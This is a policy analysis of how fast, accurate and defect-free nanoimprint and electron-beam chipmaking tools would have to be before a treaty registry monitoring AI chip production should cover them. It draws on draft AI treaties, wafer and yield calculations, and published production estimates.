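# Throughput, Overlay and Defect Thresholds for Registering Nanoimprint and Electron-Beam Chipmaking Tools

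## What a registry of chipmaking tools is for, and how non-optical tools print

Lithography is the step in chipmaking that puts a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Most lithography machines shine light on a mask, a plate carrying the pattern, and use lenses or mirrors to shrink the image onto a light-sensitive film. A much smaller group of machines prints without projecting the pattern. Nanoimprint tools press it into a liquid film with a stamp, and electron-beam tools draw it with a focused beam of electrons.

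Some researchers who want an international agreement to limit AI propose monitoring the factories that make AI chips ("fabs") and the machines inside them. One way to do this would be a registry of patterning tools. Owners would declare every machine that exceeds some measured value, the registration threshold, and inspectors would check the machines they find against the list. No such treaty is in force. Existing drafts single out only light-based machines, so they leave open which non-optical tools belong on the list.

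### Why verification starts at the fab

An agreement on AI needs something that inspectors can count. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue for computing hardware, because it is physical and therefore easier to control verifiably than data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, recommends in its *Summary* of its verification research tracking chips rather than data centres, since many data centres train no AI and the chip supply chain has bottlenecks that are easier to secure. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the light-based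 tools that print the finest patterns. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* recounts the 30-year race that gave ASML its monopoly.

Tracking chips from the factory gate onward works only if every factory is listed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into checking what states declare and ruling out hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. An unlisted source of new chips would defeat the second task. Mauricio Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), describes how a state might create such a source by under-reporting the output of declared machines, installing undeclared machines in a declared fab, or building a secret fab. To detect hidden machines, Baker suggests comparing the building with its declared design to find secret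 rooms, watching what the fab buys, and monitoring the gates for machine parts coming in and chips going out.

A tool registry would help with each of these. Inspectors could check the tools in a factory against it and estimate the most chips the site could make with its declared tools. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explain the second use in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Inspectors can tell from the presence of EUV machines what kind of chip a site can make, and the number of lithography machines limits how many it can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the research that MIRI summarised, likewise includes fab inspections to confirm that a plant has the capacity its owner claims. But inspectors can only estimate maximum output from a count of machines if they know how fast each one runs. This is a small difficulty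 for optical scanners, since current models run at broadly similar speeds, but the speeds of non-optical tools differ by factors of thousands.

All this may matter little at present. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to hide, and that even under stricter limits a fab would be easier to find than a store of hidden chips. This seems right for existing fabs. A non-optical tool would weaken the judgement only by making a smaller or less conspicuous production line possible, and whether any tool can do so depends largely on its speed and accuracy.

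### Lithography in the draft treaties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the fullest treaty text. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The drafters write that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. Under Article VI, a new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor chip plants "and key inputs to chip production", track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared cluster, and prevent unmonitored supply chains from forming. A plant that the agency could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

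The article treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips. Parties could sell chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but sales of the machines would have no such presumption, and the agency would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. If Anyone Builds It explains in its notes that the rules differ because an AI chip is useful for a few years, while a machine can produce chips for many.

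Article VI mentions EUV machines only in its notes, which suggest that monitoring could begin with memory production, logic chip fabrication, and later packaging and testing, "along with key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". Any wider coverage would have to come through Article II, which defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" as whatever a manufacturer uses to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. The definition lists lithography as an example and leaves the complete list to an annex that the drafters have not written. Nanoimprint and electron-beam writing are both forms of lithography, so the definition would cover them once someone used them to make AI chips. But it gives an inspector no test for whether it covers a machine that is idle or that its owner describes as a research instrument.

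The draft sets numerical thresholds for chips and clusters of chips, but gives no speed, accuracy or feature size for lithography. It defines an "advanced" chip as one from the 28-nanometre manufacturing generation or a finer one. A cluster comes under monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 accelerator, about 990 trillion half-precision operations per second.

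A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), keeps that definition and tightens the controls around it. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no state could build up spare capacity and then leave the agreement. As precedent, the drafters cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile plants, where inspectors weighed departing vehicles. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

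Neither version names nanoimprint or electron-beam tools in its definitions or in its article on chip production. No other published proposal found so far names them or sets a technical threshold for them. Public debate about particular machines focuses on optical ones. In the summer of 2026, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that ASML should sell its most advanced scanners only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, replied that only international agreements could set meaningful limits. In Washington, the dispute concerns an older class of optical machine, the deep-ultraviolet immersion scanner. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers, cut off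 from EUV by export controls, acquire and repurpose these scanners.

### How a fab builds a chip, and how it rates a patterning tool

A fab builds chips in layers on a wafer, today usually a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. For each layer, it deposits a thin film of metal or insulator and coats the film with resist, a liquid that hardens in place. A lithography tool prints the pattern in the resist, and a chemical bath washes away the parts that should be open. The fab then etches the film through the openings, strips the remaining resist, flattens the surface and begins the next layer. The transistors are in the bottom layers, and the wiring that connects them is above. A wafer of advanced chips goes through this cycle dozens of times before a saw cuts it into separate chips, or dies. Each time a wafer goes through a patterning tool counts as one wafer pass. A layer needs two or more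 passes if its lines are too close together for the tool to print at once.

Six terms describe how well a tool does this work. Nikon's NSR-S636E, a current optical machine, serves as a point of comparison. It is an immersion scanner, which prints with a 193 nm laser through a film of water that fills the gap between the lens and the wafer.

*Resolution* is the smallest feature the tool can print, which Nikon lists as 38 nm or finer. For optical tools, the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. In a single exposure, k cannot fall below 0.25. With λ at 193 nm and NA at 1.35, the minimum is about 36 nm, so the Nikon machine works close to the limit. Fabs print finer features on immersion scanners by passing the same layer through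 more than once. The "28 nm" in the treaty draft is the name of a manufacturing generation and does not measure any particular line on the chip.

*Overlay* is how far a printed layer is displaced from the layer beneath it. A die fails if a contact misses the wire it should touch, even if both are printed sharply. Nikon rates the NSR-S636E at 2.1 nm or better for *mix-and-match* overlay, in which the two layers are printed on different machines. Its footnote specifies that both machines are the same model. Matching a scanner to a tool of another design is harder because their distortions differ, and a fab that buys one nanoimprint or electron-beam tool for a few layers has to do this.

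*Throughput* is the number of wafer passes per hour on 300 mm wafers. Nikon's figure is at least 280 with 96 exposures on each wafer, or about one wafer every 13 seconds. Wafers per hour depends heavily on wafer size and the number of exposures. Nikon lists another of its scanners, the NSR-S215D, at 330 wafers per hour for 200 mm wafers with 46 exposures each, and at 200 per hour for 300 mm wafers with 96.

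*Defect density* is the number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre, counted here for a single layer unless the text states otherwise, and *yield* is the share of dies on a wafer that work. Nikon publishes neither for its scanners, and could hardly do so, since both depend on the resist, the mask, the cleanliness of the fab and the design of the chip. One number from its table does help, though. The largest area that the NSR-S636E exposes at once is 26 by 33 mm, or 8.6 cm², and that is also the largest die it can print in one piece. Suppose a layer has one fatal flaw for every 100 cm². A die of the full size then carries 0.086 flaws on average, and if the flaws fall at random about 92% of such dies survive the layer. After ten layers of the same quality 42% survive. (These are round numbers for illustration and describe no real process.)

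A *critical layer* is one with features so fine that only the fab's most capable patterning tool can print them. Nikon sells steppers that resolve 280 nm, scanners that resolve 110 nm and 65 nm, and immersion scanners that resolve 38 nm. In a fab equipped with these machines, the critical layers are those with features finer than 65 nm, which need an immersion scanner. The coarse upper wiring goes to cheaper machines.

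### Pressing a pattern and writing one

A nanoimprint tool spreads droplets of liquid resist on the wafer and presses a template into them. The template is a quartz stamp with the circuit pattern cut into its face. The liquid fills the recesses, ultraviolet light shining through the quartz hardens it, and the tool peels the template away, leaving the pattern standing in relief. The light only cures the resist and carries no image, so feature size is limited by how finely the template can be cut, not by wavelength. The drawbacks are that the template carries the pattern at its true size, whereas an optical mask carries it four times larger, and that the template touches every field it prints. A trapped particle can spoil a die or damage the template, and a damaged template repeats its flaw at each press. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, says nanoimprint could in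 theory match or exceed EUV but in practice has serious problems with no clear way forward.

Electron-beam direct writing needs no mask or template. Magnetic or electric fields steer a narrow beam over the wafer while a computer switches it on and off according to a design file. The electrons change how the resist dissolves where they land. At the energies these tools use, electrons have wavelengths of a few thousandths of a nanometre, so diffraction hardly matters. Learn Semis' *26 Lithography Technologies Detailed*, a set of anonymous study notes, lists the remaining limits, including blur from electrons scattering in the material and shot noise, the random variation in how many electrons land on each spot. Even with these limits, a good laboratory writer can draw lines far finer than the Nikon scanner's 38 nm. However, it draws them one spot at a time. To estimate the writing time, multiply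 the charge the resist needs per unit area by the exposed area, then divide by the beam current.

An electron beam of 100 nanoamperes, which is a high current for a laboratory instrument, takes about 353,000 seconds, or four days, to write one layer on a 300 mm wafer. This assumes a fairly sensitive resist that needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and a pattern that covers half the wafer, about 353 cm², and it excludes the time spent moving the wafer. The Nikon scanner needs 13 seconds per layer. Ten critical layers would take the electron beam about forty days per wafer.

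A registry that ranked tools by the finest feature they can print would put this machine near the top. Universities and research institutes use such writers to make prototypes and experimental devices. A resolution threshold would require all of these institutions to declare their writers, although no plausible number of the machines could produce enough accelerators to matter to a treaty. Ranking by resolution would also place the writers above the immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers are now repurposing.

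## How many wafers would matter to a treaty

The speed at which a non-optical tool starts to matter depends on how many AI accelerators a violator wants. That number determines how many working dies the violator needs, and therefore how many wafers, each of which needs several passes. Dividing the total number of passes by the hours available gives the required speed in passes per hour. Every step rests on an assumption, and together the assumptions can change the answer by a factor of a hundred.

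### Three volumes: a cluster, a training run, a national programme

The lowest volume that could matter to a treaty is the number of chips in the smallest cluster it regulates. Under *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that is 17 H100s, one more than the limit. *Article IV* requires parties to report training runs above 10^22 operations and ban runs above 10^24. The notes to *Article V* explain the 16-chip limit by calculating that 16 H100s, running in 8-bit precision at half their peak speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Sixteen chips could therefore reach the reporting limit but could not practically reach the ban.

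The drafters also chose the number because few hobbyists own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, and because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find. They think training on this scale probably poses minimal risk. Monitoring begins at this threshold, but by the drafters' reasoning a tool that could supply 17 chips a year would not be dangerous.

A more worrying volume is enough chips for one very large training run, taken here as 10^26 operations in 90 days. That is a hundred times the draft's ban. One objection to the ban is that it is too strict, since developers had already trained models with about 5 × 10^26 operations by 2025 without a catastrophe, so a treaty that governments actually signed might well have a higher limit. Real training uses only part of an H100's peak speed. At 40% utilisation the number of chips is:

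10^26 ÷ (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second

1.29 × 10^19 ÷ (0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 32,500 H100s

For comparison, IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older-generation AI chips. A cluster of 32,500 would also be hard to hide in one place. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that it is unclear whether they could locate one of 1,000.

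The largest volume is the output of a national programme. According to the American Enterprise Institute, Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the processors for its Ascend accelerators. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that the company shipped 507,000 Ascend units in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the more advanced 910C. Much of that output came from a stock of more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for Huawei in breach of export controls. As the stock runs out, the Chinese foundry SMIC has to supply the dies.

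These are outside estimates, and they vary. Patel and colleagues dismiss another reported figure of 200,000 Ascend chips as far too low. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, gets its Huawei volumes from third-party analysts.

The Huawei target of 1.6 million dies would be worth about 480,000 H100s. The 910C puts two dies in one package, so the target would make 800,000 packages, and Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The total is within the range that Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives for chips smuggled into China through 2025 (290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000). It also equals about three weeks of shipments of Google's in-house accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom, which supplies them,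 shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the worldwide total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026.

### From accelerators to wafers

An H100 contains one processor die of 814 mm², close to the largest that an optical scanner can print in one piece. The usual estimate of how many dies fit on a round wafer is:

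N = π(d/2)² / S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim, which waste more of the wafer when the die is larger. For a 300 mm wafer and an 814 mm² die, N = 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 dies before any losses to defects. The formula ignores the gaps left for the saw and the unusable strip at the wafer's edge, so a real layout may differ by a few dies.

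The calculation below assumes a yield of 50%, or 31.5 good dies out of the 63 on each wafer. The next section works out yield from defect density. For comparison, the American Enterprise Institute cites an estimate that SMIC's yield on its 5 nm process is as low as 20%.

At 50% yield, one wafer is more than enough for 17 H100s. The training run needs about 1,030 wafers. The Huawei target needs about 50,800, if its dies are as large as the H100's and the target refers to working dies.

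The world's advanced fabs complete 1,030 wafers, as many as the training run needs, in less than three hours. This is based on Epoch AI's estimate that they produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for chips shipped in 2025. The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of that total, or roughly 400,000 wafers.

The Huawei figure comes to about 4,200 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer in 2026, so Huawei would need about 7% of that capacity. They separately arrive at a similar share, estimating that SMIC could produce more than a million Ascend dies with as little as a single-digit percentage of its capacity.

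### From wafers to passes per hour

A non-optical tool would most likely print only the critical layers. Published counts of critical layers are scarce. The American Enterprise Institute says a modern 7 nm logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. The dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion scanner. That implies 24 to 48 passes on a scanner, or about 12 on a tool fine enough to print each layer in a single pass. The institute relies on a 2016 trade article written before 7 nm processors reached the market, so the count is only a rough guide.

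A comparable count is harder to find for 5 nm, the class of process used to make the H100. The number should be higher, because more layers have features too fine for an ordinary exposure. This calculation assumes 20 critical-layer passes per wafer, which allows for more layers than at 7 nm, or for a few layers that a tool has to print in two parts.

Suppose the violator spreads production over a year and the tool runs 70% of the time, leaving the rest for maintenance, cleaning and faults. That gives 6,132 working hours.

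| Volume | Good dies | Wafers | Critical-layer passes | Passes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest regulated cluster | 17 | 1 | 20 | 0.003 |
| One run of 10^26 operations | 32,500 | 1,030 | 20,600 | 3.4 |
| Huawei's 2026 target | 1,600,000 | 50,800 | 1,016,000 | 166 |

On the same assumptions, a tool that sustains one pass per hour patterns about 307 wafers a year, enough for some 9,700 H100s, which is almost exactly the size of cluster that intelligence services can probably find. All these speeds are totals for all of a violator's tools. Several slow machines could share the work, which complicates any per-machine threshold.

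The laboratory electron-beam writer described earlier needs about four days per pass. The training run would occupy more than 300 such writers for a year, which is hardly plausible. But the smallest regulated cluster needs only one wafer, which on paper would contain more than 16 good dies, and one writer could finish its 20 passes in about four months. The writers' slowness alone would not protect even the draft's ban on runs above 10^24 operations. A run of that size in 90 days takes about 325 H100s, or eleven wafers, which four writers could pattern in a year. Laboratory writers are therefore fast enough to matter unless the treaty is concerned only with thousands of chips or more.

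In practice nobody would go to that trouble for a few hundred chips while so many can be bought or smuggled. A new process would also use up many wafers in trials before its yield came near 50%, and eleven wafers leave none to spare. Both objections would be weaker if a treaty brought most existing chips under guard and a state had already developed its process on research machines.

The Huawei target requires 166 passes per hour, well below the 280 at which Nikon rates its immersion scanner. One such scanner could print the 20 critical-layer passes on every wafer if its resolution were fine enough to print each layer in a single exposure. SMIC's scanners have to split layers across multiple exposures. At 48 passes per wafer and a 20% yield, the requirement rises to about 1,000 passes per hour, or four scanners running at their rated speed.

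China has far more than four immersion machines. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese firms acquired close to 90 in 2024 alone, each with a theoretical ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year. It concludes that these could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year. That is an upper bound, because the ceiling assumes that the machines never stop. Patel and colleagues' forecast for SMIC comes to only about 720,000 wafers a year. On either figure, lithography speed does not limit a programme on this scale, and a non-optical tool would have to approach scanner speeds to add much to its output.

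### How the assumptions change the answer

The training run is the most useful case for testing the assumptions because it needs a speed between those of laboratory writers and production scanners. Each row in the table changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumption changed | Wafers | Passes per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,030 | 3.4 |
| Yield of 20% | 2,580 | 8.4 |
| Yield of 80% | 640 | 2.1 |
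| 12 passes per wafer | 1,030 | 2.0 |
| 48 passes per wafer | 1,030 | 8.1 |
| Chips 60% as good as an H100, one die each | 1,720 | 5.6 |
| Chips 60% as good as an H100, two dies each | 3,440 | 11 |
| Training in 8-bit precision at 50% utilisation | 410 | 1.3 |
| Production in 90 days | 1,030 | 14 |

Yield tends to fall as the number of exposures rises, because each one can introduce a fault. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) says that repeated exposure on older scanners dramatically reduces yield and slows production. A tool that printed each critical layer in one pass would improve both yield and speed, provided its own defect rate was low.

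A less efficient design needs more chips and may also need more silicon for each one. The 910C needs more of both, although the comparison here assumes its dies are the same size as the H100's, and smaller dies would reduce the wafer count. The 60% figure is a judgement of how the chip performs, whereas the draft defines an H100-equivalent by peak arithmetic, so the chip's count under the treaty might differ. Newer designs need fewer chips. On Epoch AI's figures, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 average 2.5 H100-equivalents each, but the wafer count falls by less than a factor of 2.5 if each accelerator contains more than one large die.

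Training in 8-bit precision would let a violator reach a given number of operations with fewer chips, because an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as half-precision ones. The draft treaty counts either the total number of operations or their half-precision equivalent, whichever is higher, so training in 8-bit would not help a violator stay under a legal limit.

The production period is the least certain assumption, because it depends on how long the violator is willing to wait. Accelerators stay useful for a few years, so a state that began early could spread the work over three years and need only 1.1 passes per hour. A state that wanted the chips within a year of starting would have to allow for the steps after patterning. Epoch AI assumes in the methodology for its chip components data that manufacturers finish the logic dies about ten weeks before the accelerators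 ship. Its shorter analysis puts fabrication about sixteen weeks before shipment. The state would therefore have to print the last wafer two to four months before its deadline, so the tools would need to run somewhat faster than the table shows.

The unfavourable assumptions (a 20% yield, 48 passes and two-die chips at 60% of an H100) together give about 67 passes per hour. The favourable ones (an 80% yield, 12 passes and 8-bit training at 50% utilisation) give about 0.5 passes per hour. Treaty drafters would have to focus mainly on the low end, because the rule has to catch competent violators as well as clumsy ones.

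That low end may also fall over time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that advances in AI capabilities or development methods would make their agreement less effective. Better methods could let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, and better chips would reduce the wafers needed for the same number of operations. A threshold in passes per hour would need regular revision, as the drafters already expect for the 16-chip limit.

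The Huawei target is less sensitive to chip quality because it is set in dies rather than computing capacity, but die size still affects the required throughput. With 650 mm² dies, about 82 fit on each wafer, and the requirement falls from 166 to about 127 passes per hour.

### What the patterning tool would not supply

Even with a fast and accurate non-optical tool, a violator would have to find most of the production line elsewhere, including a deep-ultraviolet scanner for the coarser layers. *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a congressional subcommittee, says that these scanners pattern most layers of every modern chip. If 80 lithography steps include a dozen critical layers, about 68 steps remain. For 1,030 wafers, that comes to 70,000 passes a year, or about 250 hours of work for the Nikon scanner. A violator could perhaps hide so few hours in the schedule of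 a declared fab, but it would still need access to a scanner. Scanners also depend on their makers for maintenance. According to the American Enterprise Institute, ASML's scanners in China need specialised maintenance about every six months, which the company often provides on site.

The wafers also need etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection. McGuire says five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. He estimates that a Chinese fab using only domestic machines could probably make nothing finer than 90 nm chips. A nanoimprint or electron-beam tool would remove the dependence on foreign machines for only one step, lithography.

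Memory is a separate problem because an AI accelerator needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are made in different fabs and joined to it by an advanced packaging process. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and of the main packaging process, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers, so logic was plentiful by comparison. Patel and colleagues make the same point about Huawei. They calculate that 13 million memory stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910C packages, at eight stacks each. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 packages.

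By the same ratio, a violator who made the training run's chips to the 910C's standard would need about 54,000 packages and 430,000 stacks, roughly a fifth of CXMT's expected output for the year. Meeting the Huawei target would take 6.4 million stacks. A memory shortage could therefore stop a national programme but might not stop a violator who wanted chips for a single run.

A violator could also buy the memory in advance. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the United States announcing memory controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. That is more than the Huawei target would need and sixteen times what the single run would need. A treaty with a similar gap between signature and entry into force would encourage similar stockpiling.

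*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that building a whole chip supply chain in secret appears very difficult, and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. The estimate of 1,030 wafers applies to the narrower risk of a state that already has memory, packaging and ordinary scanners, legally or from stockpiles, and lacks only a machine for the critical layers. A few passes per hour would be enough for that state if the layers lined up and enough of the dies worked.

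## Overlay and defect levels that working accelerators require

A sharp line on a test wafer demonstrates a tool's resolution, but a working accelerator also needs each line to sit on the right feature in the layer below, with almost no breaks or bridges across about eight square centimetres of circuitry. On the assumptions used above, the tool must do this twenty times on every wafer. Poor overlay or a high defect density spoils dies, so the violator needs more wafers and a faster tool to pattern them.

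### How far a layer may be displaced

A contact, the small metal plug that joins a wire to the layer beneath, has higher resistance if it lands slightly off centre, because it touches less metal. According to *Overlay Measurement*, an online teaching text on chipmaking, the overlay limit applies to every pair of layers that must line up. A modern logic process has several dozen lithography steps, so it must meet that many overlay limits at once.

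The permitted overlay error shrinks with the spacing of the features. Sreenivasan (2017), in *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*, puts it at less than a quarter of the smallest half-pitch. Semiconductor Engineering's *How Overlay Keeps Pace With EUV Patterning* gives a looser limit of 30% of feature size. In the 3 nm generation, the tightest metal lines repeat every 22 nm, a half-pitch of 11 nm, so the limit is less than 2.75 nm under the first rule and 3.3 nm under the second.

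| Process generation | Overlay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 µm, around 2000 | 65 nm | Industry roadmap requirement | Staples and colleagues |
| 7 nm | 3.5 nm | Requirement on product wafers | *ASML ships Twinscan NXT2000i scanner* |
| 5 nm and 3 nm, around 2022 | 2 to 2.5 nm | Achieved on product wafers | Semiconductor Engineering |

The oldest figure comes from *Overlay budget considerations for an all-scanner fab* (Staples, Muehle and colleagues, 2000). The 7 nm figure is the least reliable because its source, *ASML ships Twinscan NXT2000i scanner* (2018), is a blog's copy of a news report. The newest figure comes from Jan Mulkens, a senior engineer at ASML, who told Semiconductor Engineering what leading logic and memory customers were running. He did not give separate figures for 5 nm and 3 nm.

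The overlay requirement should eventually stop tightening. The *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2022), from the engineering association IEEE, forecasts that the smallest half-pitch will fall from 12 nm in 2022 to 10 nm in 2025 and 8 nm in 2028, then stay there. By Sreenivasan's rule, the overlay limit would fall from 3 nm to 2.5 nm and level off at 2 nm.

Coarser layers need much less accurate overlay. Nikon rates its immersion scanners at 2.1 to 2.5 nm, its scanners for 65 nm features at 4 to 5 nm, and those for 110 nm features at 6 to 15 nm. A violator could therefore align the upper wiring on an old scanner without much trouble, while critical layers would be difficult to align with each other.

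The figures for 7 nm and later are for on-product overlay, which a fab measures on real wafers and which includes errors that the patterning tool did not cause, such as warping from earlier heating and film deposition. Engineers usually state overlay as the average error plus three standard deviations, which covers about 99.7% of points if the errors follow a normal distribution. The machine's own rating has to be lower than the on-product limit. Raaijmakers, writing for the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips, gives 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i, the ASML scanner in the 2018 report. If independent errors add as squares, this leaves √(3.5² − 1.4²), or about 3.2 nm, for all other errors.

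Overlay is only one cause of *edge placement error*, the gap between an edge's intended and actual positions. Chris Mack, of the software company Fractilia, told Semiconductor Engineering that random effects would cause about half of this error at 3 nm, leaving less than half for overlay and variation in line width. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) instead cites simulations that attribute 40% to overlay and 25% to rough line edges.

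Both accounts imply that a tool that prints rough edges needs better overlay than one that prints smooth edges. In a separate paper, Mack (2023) found that changing the random errors by about a tenth of a nanometre changes the tolerable overlay by whole nanometres. The limits in the table are therefore approximate, and a tool that misses one by a few tenths of a nanometre might still work with a design that tolerates more error.

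Chipmakers can also build that tolerance into the process. In a fully self-aligned via, an extra layer of insulator guides the etch, so the hole can be larger and somewhat off centre without touching the wrong wire. IEEE's 2023 edition expects fabs to need this technique once lines repeat every 20 nm. However, the materials that guide the etch best tend to slow signals in the wires.

### Overlay on one machine and between two

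Overlay depends on which machine printed the layer beneath. Every patterning tool distorts its pattern slightly, in much the same way each time. If tool A displaces a point x on the wafer by f_A(x) and tool B displaces it by f_B(x), the overlay error at that point is f_A(x) − f_B(x) plus random error. When one machine prints both layers, the repeated distortion cancels and mostly random error remains. Overlay between layers printed on the same machine is called *single-machine overlay*, which Nikon calls "machine-to-self" accuracy.

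Cadence, a chip-design software company, notes on its blog that overlay is typically much better when the same EUV scanner exposes both layers, but that high-volume fabs cannot work this way. Sreenivasan reported in 2017 that Canon's nanoimprint machine achieved overlay of 2.1 nm against its own layers and about 4 nm against layers from an immersion scanner.

A violator making chips for a single training run might avoid the mix-and-match problem that commercial fabs face. At 3.4 passes per hour, one tool could print all twenty critical passes on every wafer, so the single-machine overlay figure would apply to the layers that must align most closely. Nanoimprint would still have some mismatch, because each layer needs its own template and no two templates have exactly the same errors. Even so, a registry that considered only mix-and-match figures could underrate a machine on a small dedicated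 line.

Fabs can also rework a wafer with poor overlay. According to Semiconductor Engineering, they check the pattern's position after developing the resist, and if the wafer fails, they can strip the resist and print the layer again. If half of all passes failed this check, the training run would need 6.8 passes per hour instead of 3.4. Rework helps only when the error varies between attempts, because a fixed mismatch between two machines would reappear.

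The violator would also need machines to measure overlay. Fabs may use two to four of them for each EUV scanner, though a slow patterning tool would presumably need fewer. Inspectors could watch for these purchases too.

### From defect density to working dies

The earlier yield example rests on a simple formula for flaws that fall at random and independently of one another. A die of area A that goes through n layers, each with defect density D, has A × n × D fatal flaws on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives the chance that it has none:

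Y = exp(−A × n × D)

This formula covers only defects from patterning the critical layers. Etching, deposition and polishing add more, so the real yield would be lower.

On a die the size of the H100's (8.14 cm²), one layer with 0.1 defects per cm² produces 0.81 defects on average, and 44% of dies have none. With twenty layers at 0.01 defects per cm² each, the average is 1.63 and about 20% of dies have none. With twenty layers at 0.1, the average is 16.3 and roughly one die in twelve million has none.

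A *chiplet*, a small die that the manufacturer joins to others in one package, has a much higher yield. With twenty layers at 0.1 defects per cm² each, about 14% of 1 cm² chiplets work.

A lower yield means more wafers, so the defect density also determines how fast the tool has to be. With no defects, the 32,500 H100s for the training run would need 516 wafers, and a tool working 70% of the year could pattern their critical layers at 1.7 passes per hour. Dividing that rate by the yield gives the speed needed at each defect density. The chiplet columns assume that a package needs the same area of silicon whether it contains one large die or many small ones.

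| Flaws per cm² per layer | Yield, 8.14 cm² die | Passes per hour | Yield, 1 cm² chiplet | Passes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 85% | 2.0 | 98% | 1.4 |
| 0.004 | 52% | 3.2 | 92% | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 20% | 8.6 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 4% | 44 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.8% | 220 | 55% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | almost none | about 20 million | 14% | 10 |

Large dies quickly become impractical as flaw density rises. At 0.01 flaws per cm² a fairly slow tool is enough, but at 0.03 the violator needs most of the speed of a Nikon immersion scanner. The 50% yield assumed in the earlier wafer calculation corresponds to 0.0043 flaws per cm² per layer. For chiplets, the required speed rises only about sevenfold between the top and bottom rows, so a tool that could never make H100-sized dies might still make enough chiplets for a training run.

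### What makes a given defect density less damaging

Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies defect-free than the Poisson formula predicts. A common correction is Y = (1 + AnD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α at 2, an 8.14 cm² die with twenty layers at 0.01 defects per cm² per layer has a yield of 30%, compared with 20% under the Poisson formula. At 0.1 defects per cm² per layer, the yield is 1.2% instead of almost nothing. The training run would then need about 140 passes per hour, so a tool with that many defects is inadequate even with clustering.

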